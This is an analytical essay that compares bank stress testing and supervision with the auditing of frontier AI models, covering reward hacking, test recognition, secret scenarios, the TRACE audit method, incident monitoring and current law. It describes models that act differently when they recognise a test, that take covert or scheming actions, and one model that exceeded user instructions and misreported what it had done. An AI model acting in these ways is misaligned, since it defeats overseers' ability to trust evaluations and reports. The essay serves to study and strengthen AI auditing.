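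The AI record has little comparable to the 31 open findings at Silicon Valley Bank. The nearest case is Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.6 after Apollo Research had declined to assess it. Apollo's decision was at most a warning about the evidence, not a finding that the model was dangerous, and it had no visible consequence. Mehta argues that AI developers and governments have built far more tools for discovering risks than ways to act on them, which would make it more likely that known problems go unaddressed.

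### Managers and training algorithms

A bank manager who rearranges assets to reduce the capital the bank must hold knows what the rule rewards and can decide that the saving is not worth a fine. A training algorithm makes no such decision and adjusts the model towards whatever the developer scores highly, even if the score is a poor match for what the developer wants.

*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) describes this problem in terms of bank risk management. It cites work by Skalse and colleagues showing that, without restrictive assumptions, most pairs of a scored goal and a true goal are "hackable", which roughly means that some change in behaviour would raise the score while making the true result worse. The proof shows that such a change is possible in principle, but does not establish how often training finds one.

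Training can also go wrong because the scoring is inaccurate. Kutasov and colleagues tried using the reward model from Claude's ordinary training to choose honeypot responses, but this worked even worse than their simple filter for misconduct, which had helped only a little. They suspect that the reward model, like Claude itself, was poor at recognising good behaviour in those situations. Nobody stood to gain from the mistake, so an auditor looking only for a motive would have missed it.

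The remedies differ as well. Large fines and redress gave British firms less reason to mis-sell insurance, but a regulator cannot fine a model. AI companies do have managers, who may want to release a product before a competitor does. An auditor of AI therefore has to consider both that training may fit the model to the test and that managers may prefer fixes that improve a published score. The financial cases are a better guide to how managers behave than to what training does.

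### Harm without a common unit or a buffer

To get the expected loss on a loan, a bank multiplies the probability of default, the share lost in a default and the amount owed. Nagaraj and Lee propose a similar formula for an AI agent:

Expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × reach

Reach covers the accounts, records or systems that the action can affect. If the agent has a chance h of acting harmfully at each step and takes T steps before anyone reviews its work, the probability of at least one harmful action is

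1 − (1 − h)^T

With h at 0.1%, this comes to 9.5% over 100 steps and 18.1% over 200. Nagaraj and Lee's formula therefore gives slightly less than double, though they describe the increase as more than proportional.

Severity depends on how much of the harm somebody can undo:

Severity = size of the harm × (1 − chance of detecting it in time × chance of repairing it once detected)

With an 80% chance of detection and a 50% chance of repair, severity falls by 40%. If the agent has sent confidential data to a stranger, the chance of repair may be zero, in which case better detection does not reduce severity.

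Multiplying separate averages for the three factors can badly understate the expected harm, because an attacker may increase all of them at once. In one simulation by Nagaraj and Lee, the true expected harm was 2.1 times the product of the averages. Attacks affected 3% of sessions but accounted for 98% of the worst 1%. Nagaraj and Lee chose the inputs to illustrate the problem, so these figures don't measure its actual size.

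The comparison with a loan breaks down because an agent's harms have no obvious common unit. A bank can add up its losses in pounds, but an agent might leak a password, send a mistaken payment and break a regulation in one session. Nagaraj and Lee object that any exchange rate between these harms is a value judgement presented as a constant. They are right, but courts already put a monetary value on many such harms, and risk weights contain judgements too.

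A more serious difference is that AI has no buffer like bank capital. Capital absorbs losses from any cause, so a stress test can use the wrong scenario and still do some good. An AI test with the wrong scenario produces a fix for the wrong problem, and if that fix does not generalise, it gives no protection against the real one. Gaps in a test therefore matter more for AI than for a bank with plenty of capital.

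Limits on what an agent can do come closest to a general buffer. An agent without access to a payment system cannot misuse it, whatever its reason for trying. Nagaraj and Lee prove that only this kind of prevention, not monitoring, can deal with irreversible harm, assuming that review cannot intercept an irreversible action. That assumption is false where a person has to approve each payment before it goes out.

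### A subject that can be copied

Frame and colleagues had to reconstruct part of the test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac before they could try better equations in it. AI researchers, by contrast, can copy a model, change one thing and compare the two versions. The steering experiments in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* did this with test awareness, but a supervisor cannot make a bank's staff unaware that an examination is under way.

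Examining a model internally is easier than examining a bank, but the results are harder to interpret. A conduit's contracts stated who would pay if investors left, and a Lehman manager wrote in plain English that cost was irrelevant. A model's internals are numbers, and *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) warns that researchers have no reliable one-to-one mapping between how a model represents its situation, what it says about that situation and what it then does.

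Copying a model also doesn't reproduce the conditions in which people use it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent with read-only access in a test environment poses a different risk from the same product with live credentials. An agent's risk can also change when the company adds a tool or widens its access, even if nobody has decided to accept more risk.

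AI models change within months. Mehta contrasts credit cycles, which last years, with advances in AI, which take weeks to quarters and leave supervisors less time to think. OFHEO's equations took years to go badly wrong, while a new version of a model can make last month's test results out of date on the day it is released. One advantage of this speed is that evaluators can rerun an old test on a new model almost at once, whereas Silicon Valley Bank was not due to take the Fed's test until six years after Congress relaxed the rules.

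### Proposals that borrow from bank supervision

Mehta would have AI developers do more testing, auditing and isolation as the measured risk of a model rises, much as a bank needs more capital for riskier assets. One of the proposed measures is

Compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Training compute is the computing power used to train the model, adjusted for efficiency. Autonomy and reach are each rated from 0 to 1. A model with 100 units of compute, an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.5 scores 40 (100 × 0.8 × 0.5). If its developer persuades assessors to rate its autonomy at 0.4 instead, the score drops to 20, even though the model is as dangerous as before.

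Mehta recognises this problem and calls the parallel with banks' risk weights exact. The proposed remedies include standard tables for choosing the numbers and outside audits of those choices. They are modelled on bank rules such as the international floor that stops a bank from using its own models to reduce its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the standard figure.

Another weakness of the formula, which Mehta presents as an advantage, is that it measures autonomy relative to the most autonomous system in the industry. If a competitor builds a system twice as autonomous as the current leader, the autonomy figure for an unchanged model falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and its risk score halves, even though the industry has become more dangerous.

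Mehta also proposes a robustness score based on a standing set of tests. Claude's honeypot training shows how a developer could raise such a score without improving behaviour elsewhere. Another proposed measure counts hours of adversarial testing, weighted by the testers' independence and access. For equally independent testers, 100 hours with full access to the model would count as much as 500 hours of questioning it from outside. This measures effort, and Mehta concedes that a heavily tested model is not always safer.

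The plan assumes that governments want financial-style rules for AI, that major developers will comply, and that the measures can guide policy without developers gaming them until they are useless. Experience with capital ratios casts the most doubt on the third assumption.

Hsu and colleagues make a narrower proposal, in which a firm states what one agent may do, in which setting and with which controls, then tests that claim. A significant change, such as a new model version, could invalidate the result. The method works only if the firm can list everything the agent can do, which Hsu and colleagues admit may be hard for firms with a mix of old systems. Firms assess themselves at the first two of three levels, and they have an incentive to describe their agents favourably. The proposal is a working draft without trial results, and it does not explain how to keep tests trustworthy when agents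 recognise them.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) draws on financial auditing rather than bank supervision. It compares a developer's system card to a company's financial statements, and the developer's safeguards to a company's internal controls. It also cites the scandals at Enron and the German payments company Wirecard as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients. That warning applies easily to AI auditors, since only a handful of companies build the most advanced models. The comparison with financial statements is looser, because an accountant can check that a company's assets equal its debts plus its equity but, as Mehta notes, there is no such equation to audit for AI capability.

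### The case that the comparison misleads

Michael Hsu warned in the Systemic Risk Centre note against assuming that AI is "close enough" to things banks already know how to manage. Before 2008, investors and regulators found it convenient to treat all AAA-rated debt much the same, whether it was a sound company's bonds or a complex security built from risky mortgages, and this hid a growing danger.

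A capital-style ratio for AI could also mislead people. They know roughly what it means for a bank to be well capitalised, and might take the same comfort from a similar-looking score for a model. But the score would not be based on a common unit of loss, and there are few past disasters to calibrate it against. If it proved wrong, no institution could step in the way a central bank can lend to a bank in trouble. A borrowed measure could therefore be worse than none, because regulators or customers might rely on it and stop checking for risks themselves.

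Mehta raises this objection to the proposal and answers that it borrows the function of bank rules, not their form. The measures would be a starting point, to be calibrated in pilot exercises and rejected if necessary. That is a good answer as long as the results don't affect developers. Once the measures determine how much testing a developer must pay for, the developer has a reason to improve its numbers before anyone knows what they mean.

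A better reply is to claim less for the comparison. In the example of the developer who fixed only 50 situations out of 1,000, the problem required only a partial sample and pressure to pass, which exist in both AI and banking. It did not depend on money, capital or a dishonest manager. This is enough to conclude that a pass after a targeted fix is weak evidence, and that evaluators need cases the fix was not designed for. It does not help determine how large a safety margin a model needs or whether a penalty would change its behaviour.

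Hsu's own work supports this. A year after warning against forcing AI into existing bank frameworks, he was the lead author of the proposal for testing agents in finance. The proposal takes its levels of autonomy largely from automated driving and has no equivalent of a capital ratio, but it still requires a claim that a test can prove wrong.

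## What the financial record suggests for AI audits

Few outside examinations of AI models would count as an audit in banking. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes practice at the end of 2025, when most outside evaluators could only send a model requests and read its answers, like any customer. They usually examined a model once, and developers often changed it afterwards without inviting them back. Developers took part voluntarily and had a lot of influence over the timing, the scope and what evaluators could publish.

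The people designing AI audits still have most of their choices open, though perhaps not for long. Microsoft published Judge's paper on bank stress tests with seven others, on fields such as aviation and medicines. In its summary, Microsoft reports that the experts agreed early design choices are hard to undo. The Fed's experience fits this, since banks had a stronger case for making the Fed publish its test once the results determined their capital requirements.

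### Four levels of access

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance, which differ in how much the auditor can see and how much they must take on trust. The costs are loose estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | Access | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Requests to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
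| 2 | Months, $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of training and testing logs, decision records, staff interviews | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Several years, several million dollars a year | All models and training data, with authority to examine anything | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4 | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections by several teams | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

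A level 1 auditor mostly believes what the company says. Lehman Brothers told the rating agencies that its leverage was falling without mentioning Repo 105, and an AI developer could mislead a level 1 auditor in the same way. At level 2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, for instance by repeating some of the developer's tests and checking that customers are using the model that was tested. The proposal recommends level 1 as a minimum for all leading developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced, and describes levels 3 and 4 as not yet feasible.

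Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as Apollo Research and METR, so they would gain from more demand for audits. Their argument for auditing the whole company is still good. An auditor can correctly find that a developer's main product is well controlled but miss a riskier internal version with wider permissions, much as an examiner who read only a bank's balance sheet in 2006 would have missed its conduits.

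### Scenarios the developer has not seen

The auditor should choose some scenarios and keep them secret, so that the developer cannot fix only the cases in the test. This costs more than using a public benchmark, because experts must write new scenarios and each one loses most of its value once a developer trains on it. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that developers promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's tests. Auditors can also plant canary data, distinctive text that would later reveal whether a model had trained on the material. The strongest protection is a sealed computing environment, where the developer cannot watch the test and the auditor cannot copy the model. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use.

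A secret scenario is of little use if it closely resembles the training data. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) examines data for testing guards, which are programs that approve or block an agent's actions. One dataset contained 1,220 steps from four domains. The researchers built a rule that used only the tool's name and assigned the label, safe or unsafe, that the tool had most often had in the rule's training examples.

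They measured the rule by its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a guard catches most unsafe steps and most of its alarms are justified. The rule scored 0.901 when the held-out steps came from the same domains as the training examples, but 0.495 when the researchers held out a whole domain at a time, because most of the tools in the held-out domain were missing from the training examples. An auditor who held out steps at random would therefore have given a high score to a rule that was only a memorised list of tool names.

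Demirkiran and Ernstberger recommend holding out whole domains. For an agent that handles payments, an auditor might hold out an entire industry or type of tool. But very unfamiliar tests may be a poor guide to how the agent will perform in its actual work, so the auditor needs some familiar ones as well.

Auditors also need to replace scenarios regularly, or their tests will become outdated, as the equations for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did. But if all the scenarios change at once, nobody can tell whether a better score reflects a better model or an easier test. It helps to keep some secret scenarios for several rounds and to run the new ones on the previous model.

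An auditor can publish the kinds of misconduct it looks for, the scoring rules and the pass mark, and keep only the scenarios secret. That would give developers something like the truthful but vague hint in Matsuno's example. The auditor can also release old scenarios as it retires them, at a rate its supply can sustain. An auditor with 500 scenarios that discloses 50 per audit will run out after ten audits, which is less than a year if the developer releases a new version every month.

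### Several scenarios and reverse stress tests

Feldberg (2024) argued for several scenarios, telling Congress that "financial crises tend to emanate from unexpected places." AI developers already use far more scenarios than bank supervisors do, and Anthropic's automated audit has about 1,150. But coverage depends on how much the scenarios differ, and a thousand variations on blackmail would leave as large a gap as a single recession scenario did in the European stress tests.

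The auditor should also report each kind of scenario separately. If an agent misbehaves in 12% of cases of one kind and never in the other three, its average across all four is 3%, which makes the agent look safer than it is in the first kind.

In a reverse stress test, the auditor starts with a disaster and works out what must have allowed it. Suppose a hospital's AI assistant has published patients' records. It must have been able to read the records and send data outside the hospital. Something must have prompted it to send them, perhaps a malicious email or a badly worded request, and no person or filter stopped it. The auditor can then test each of these conditions, and may even find that the hospital should simply remove the assistant's ability to send data outside. The exercise mostly takes experts' time, and the result depends on their imagination and on someone acting on what they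 find.

People who test AI in finance seem to favour such methods. Goel's *Evaluating Emerging AI Systems in Financial Services* summarises a workshop that the Alan Turing Institute organised with the Financial Conduct Authority in April 2026 for more than 30 leaders from banks, insurers and regulators. In an anonymous poll, participants considered stress tests and adversarial tests more informative about how agents behave in use than benchmarks or trials in isolated environments. The poll did not include live testing as an option. Participants also thought the most underestimated risk was failures that become visible only in live, connected systems, and no set of laboratory scenarios will fully cover those.

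### How the developer trained against the tests

An auditor who had seen only Claude's honeypot scores could not have distinguished the honeypot training from training on the advice data, even though the advice data worked far better outside the honeypots. The auditor should ask which tests influenced the training, what the developer changed after each failure, and how many versions it tried.

The number of versions matters even if nobody trains on the test. Suppose a developer makes 20 versions of a model, each of which misbehaves 5% of the time, and runs each one 100 times. Any single version has about a 4% chance of misbehaving no more than once. But the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is

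1 − 0.963^20 ≈ 53%

The developer can then pick that version and report a failure rate of 1% or less, although the version is no better than the others. If the auditor runs it on 100 new scenarios, the expected number of failures is again five.

Kutasov and colleagues voluntarily disclosed much of this information about Claude. Under the proposed assurance levels, a level 1 auditor would get only the company's statements about training, while a level 2 auditor would also see samples of the logs. Developers will object that training data is a trade secret, which is a fair reason to restrict who sees it. The review should not punish a developer for repairing a failure, so the auditor can report separate scores for tests that influenced the training and tests that did not.

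### Narrowing a claim with TRACE

Vishwarupe and colleagues designed TRACE (Test-Recognition Audit for Claim Evaluation) to work with the tests developers already run. It narrows a developer's safety claim to what the evidence supports. How it narrows the claim depends on the kind of claim and on how the model's behaviour in tests differs from its behaviour in ordinary use.

| Claim | Evidence | What remains |
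|---|---|---|
| "The model can deceive its user" | It did so in a test | The claim stands |
| "It deceives users in 2% of cases" | Behaviour differs between tests and use | The rate holds only for the test conditions |
| "It deceives users in at most 5% of cases in ordinary use" | The rate outside tests appears to exceed 5% | The developer withdraws the claim about ordinary use |
| Any claim about ordinary use | Nobody can estimate the difference | The claim counts as weakened until someone can |

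Suppose a developer sells an agent that reads suppliers' invoices and pays them. The developer claims that in ordinary use the agent makes an unauthorised payment in no more than 0.5% of jobs. In the developer's tests, it did so in two of 1,000 jobs, or 0.2%. With invented figures, an audit could go like this:

1. The auditor makes the claim measurable. A job counts as a failure if the payment record contains a payment that is missing from the approval list. The same rule applies in every setting, so no one has to judge the agent's explanations. The auditor also records the model version, instructions and tools.
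2. The auditor rebuilds 2,000 jobs from the records of three kinds of company that have agreed to this, with a simulated payment system in place of the real one. Reviewers try to distinguish the rebuilt jobs from the developer's tests and list any differences they notice. The agent may notice others.
3. The auditor looks for signs that the agent recognises tests. It mentions testing in 6% of the developer's tests and 0.5% of the rebuilt jobs. This is a reason to investigate further, but it does not show what the agent would do in ordinary use.
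4. The agent makes unauthorised payments in 24 of the 2,000 rebuilt jobs, or 1.2%. If the jobs are independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.8% to 1.8%, so the rate is clearly above 0.5%.
5. The auditor changes one feature of the developer's tests at a time. More realistic company names leave the failure rate at 0.2%. But the test instructions also contain a reminder that every payment needs approval, which few customers include. Without it, the rate rises to 1.0%.

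The Evaluation Differential is 0.2 − 1.2, or −1.0 percentage points. The claim fails if the differential is below 0.2 − 0.5, or −0.3 points, so the developer has to withdraw it. The auditor could instead write:

> When reminded about approval, this version made unauthorised payments in 0.2% of the developer's simulated jobs. It did so in 1.2% of jobs rebuilt from the records of three kinds of company. The evidence does not support an upper limit of 0.5% on this rate in ordinary use. The audit did not cover fraudulent invoices or later versions.

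The audit also points to an easy repair. The reminder explains most of the gap, rather than recognition of the test, so the developer could build the reminder into the product. The auditor would then need to test it on new jobs to see whether it works for customers.

Changing one feature at a time is worth the effort because models react differently to the same detail. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger replaced the names of tools with meaningless labels, the share of steps blocked by Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as a guard, rose by 11.5 percentage points, while the share blocked by GPT-5.6 Luna rose by only about one point. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a detail that did not affect one model will not affect another.

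Vishwarupe and colleagues have so far applied TRACE only to published results. They conclude that the evidence on OpenAI's anti-scheming training supports a reduction in covert actions under test conditions but cannot establish one in ordinary use. That seems right, but they also write that the reduction came at least partly from awareness of being tested. This claim goes too far, because Schoen and colleagues said only that they could not rule it out.

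The hardest part of TRACE is deciding what counts as ordinary use. If the developer alone decides, it can choose conditions in which its model behaves well. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore want outsiders to be able to challenge the choice. They also warn that developers may narrow their claims to avoid failing, so the final report should show the original claim beside the narrower one.

### Following up incidents after release

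An auditor's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a developer changes the model or the software around it. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that a certificate lapse after any important change, and that automated checks be used to detect changes between full audits. Incidents in real use are another reason to reopen an audit, because they can reveal failures that no auditor thought to test for.

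Judge notes that the designers of the 2009 bank test could base its scenario on hardships the economy was already facing. AI auditors can similarly base tests on real incidents. They should recreate the incident, vary the circumstances to find the cause, and add a range of related cases to the test. If they add only the exact incident, the developer can patch that case and nothing else. The UK AI Security Institute took the broader approach when it replayed the Mythos 5 attack under varied conditions.

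Finding incidents takes a lot of work. If an agent misbehaves in 0.01% of sessions, someone would need to examine about 30,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. An automatic monitor could scan a million sessions, which would contain about 100 cases. If it caught 80% of them and raised a false alarm in 0.1% of harmless sessions, staff would have to read about 1,080 sessions to find 80 real cases. Participants at the Turing workshop named timely detection by monitoring as one of the hardest things to establish. They also wanted firms to share information about incidents more systematically. At present, a bank that buys a model from another company may see only its inputs and outputs.

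### A remedy agreed before the test

Judge argues that supervisors are reluctant to run a public test that might reveal bad news unless they can contain the damage. In 2009 they could be strict because Congress had already given the Treasury $700 billion, which it could use to recapitalise any bank that did badly and could not raise enough from investors. Investors could believe the results partly because supervisors had no need to hide bad ones.

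No fund can make a dangerous model safe, but the argument about incentives still applies. If a regulator can only approve a model or shut down a service that millions of people use, it will be tempted to approve. It needs milder remedies that are ready to use. The developer could keep the previous version available, switch off one tool, require a person to approve certain actions or limit access to certain customers. The regulator and developer should agree in advance which results lead to which remedy. Bank supervisors do this in backtesting, where a bank's capital requirement rises with the number of breaches.

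Stronger consequences also give developers more reason to fit their models to the test. Microsoft's summary describes bank stress tests as possibly more useful for learning about risks than for triggering enforcement. This fits exploratory scenarios but hardly the main American test, whose results feed directly into capital requirements. AI auditors would do well to use both kinds of test. A few with fresh scenarios could have fixed consequences, while a larger set could be used only to find problems.

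In September 2026 a failed test stopped a release. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October in ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). Researchers raised concerns during internal testing. The model could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to report accurately what it had done (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

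This is evidence that a developer's own tests can lead it to withhold a product. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision, so the case shows little about what would happen if a developer wanted to release a model that had failed an outside test. Withholding a model is also much easier than withdrawing one that customers already depend on.

OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. An auditor would want to know whether OpenAI had trained it on scenarios similar to the ones its predecessor failed, and how the model did on unfamiliar ones.

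### What the law requires in December 2026

European law comes closest to requiring an outside audit. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and to reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. The Act leaves much of the detail to a voluntary code of practice. Developers that sign it must have independent evaluators examine their models, including after release, at least if they can find qualified ones. The code exempts models that are sufficiently similar to one already shown to be safe. When *Frontier AI Auditing* appeared in January 2026, many developers had signed the code, but Meta and the Chinese companies had not.

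California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure and does not require an independent audit. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes the extent to which they used outside evaluators. They must notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days. They must also send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, which partly addresses the danger that a developer will keep a risky model internal. A violation can cost up to $1 million.

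New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles the Californian law but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an oversight office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, so the office will have colleagues who know how firms adapt to a test.

According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, the European code fully covers deliberate misuse and unintended behaviour by a model, while the two state laws cover them only partly. Both state laws largely let the developer choose the tests.

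### Secret tests, private data and paid auditors

A developer that fails a secret test may reasonably ask how it can defend itself, and banks made the same complaint about the Fed's models. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests letting developers correct factual errors before the auditor reports, and keeping records that would let another auditor repeat the work. Auditors can also register their questions and pass marks before they see any results, so they can't adjust the standard afterwards. But a developer can contest a failure only if it sees the scenario, and then the auditor has to replace that scenario. As a compromise, a second auditor, bound by the same confidentiality, could decide disputed cases. This would delay a release, but the test would stay useful because the developer wouldn't see the scenario.

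Comparing tests with ordinary use creates a privacy problem, because customers' conversations and documents can contain medical, financial or commercial secrets. An auditor could use only the records of people who have agreed, but those people may use the model differently from everyone else. Removing names and details is another option, but it could make the records look artificial and help the model recognise a test. Running the analysis inside the developer's systems and releasing only totals would protect customers better. The auditor would then depend on the developer to supply complete records, and would need at least some checks on the underlying logs.

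The most serious of the three objections is that evaluators depend on the developer. They need its permission to examine the next model, and sometimes its money, so they may soften their criticism even if their fee doesn't depend on the result. In other fields, auditors often have to limit the share of their income from any one client, typically to 10% or 15%. An auditor needs at least seven clients to stay below 15%. Few AI auditors could find seven leading developers to work for, although they could also take on other clients.

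*Frontier AI Auditing* lists other ways to pay auditors, such as through insurers, a regulator-run fund or an industry levy, but does not choose between them because there is little evidence on which works best. Insurers have reason to estimate the losses they cover accurately, but less reason to care about harm that no policy covers. A levy would mean developers no longer paid their auditors directly, and a regulator could then assign auditors so that developers could not shop for a lenient one. Auditors would still have to be recruited, and the proposal estimates that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on evaluating the safety of leading AI models for specialist non-profits and government institutes.
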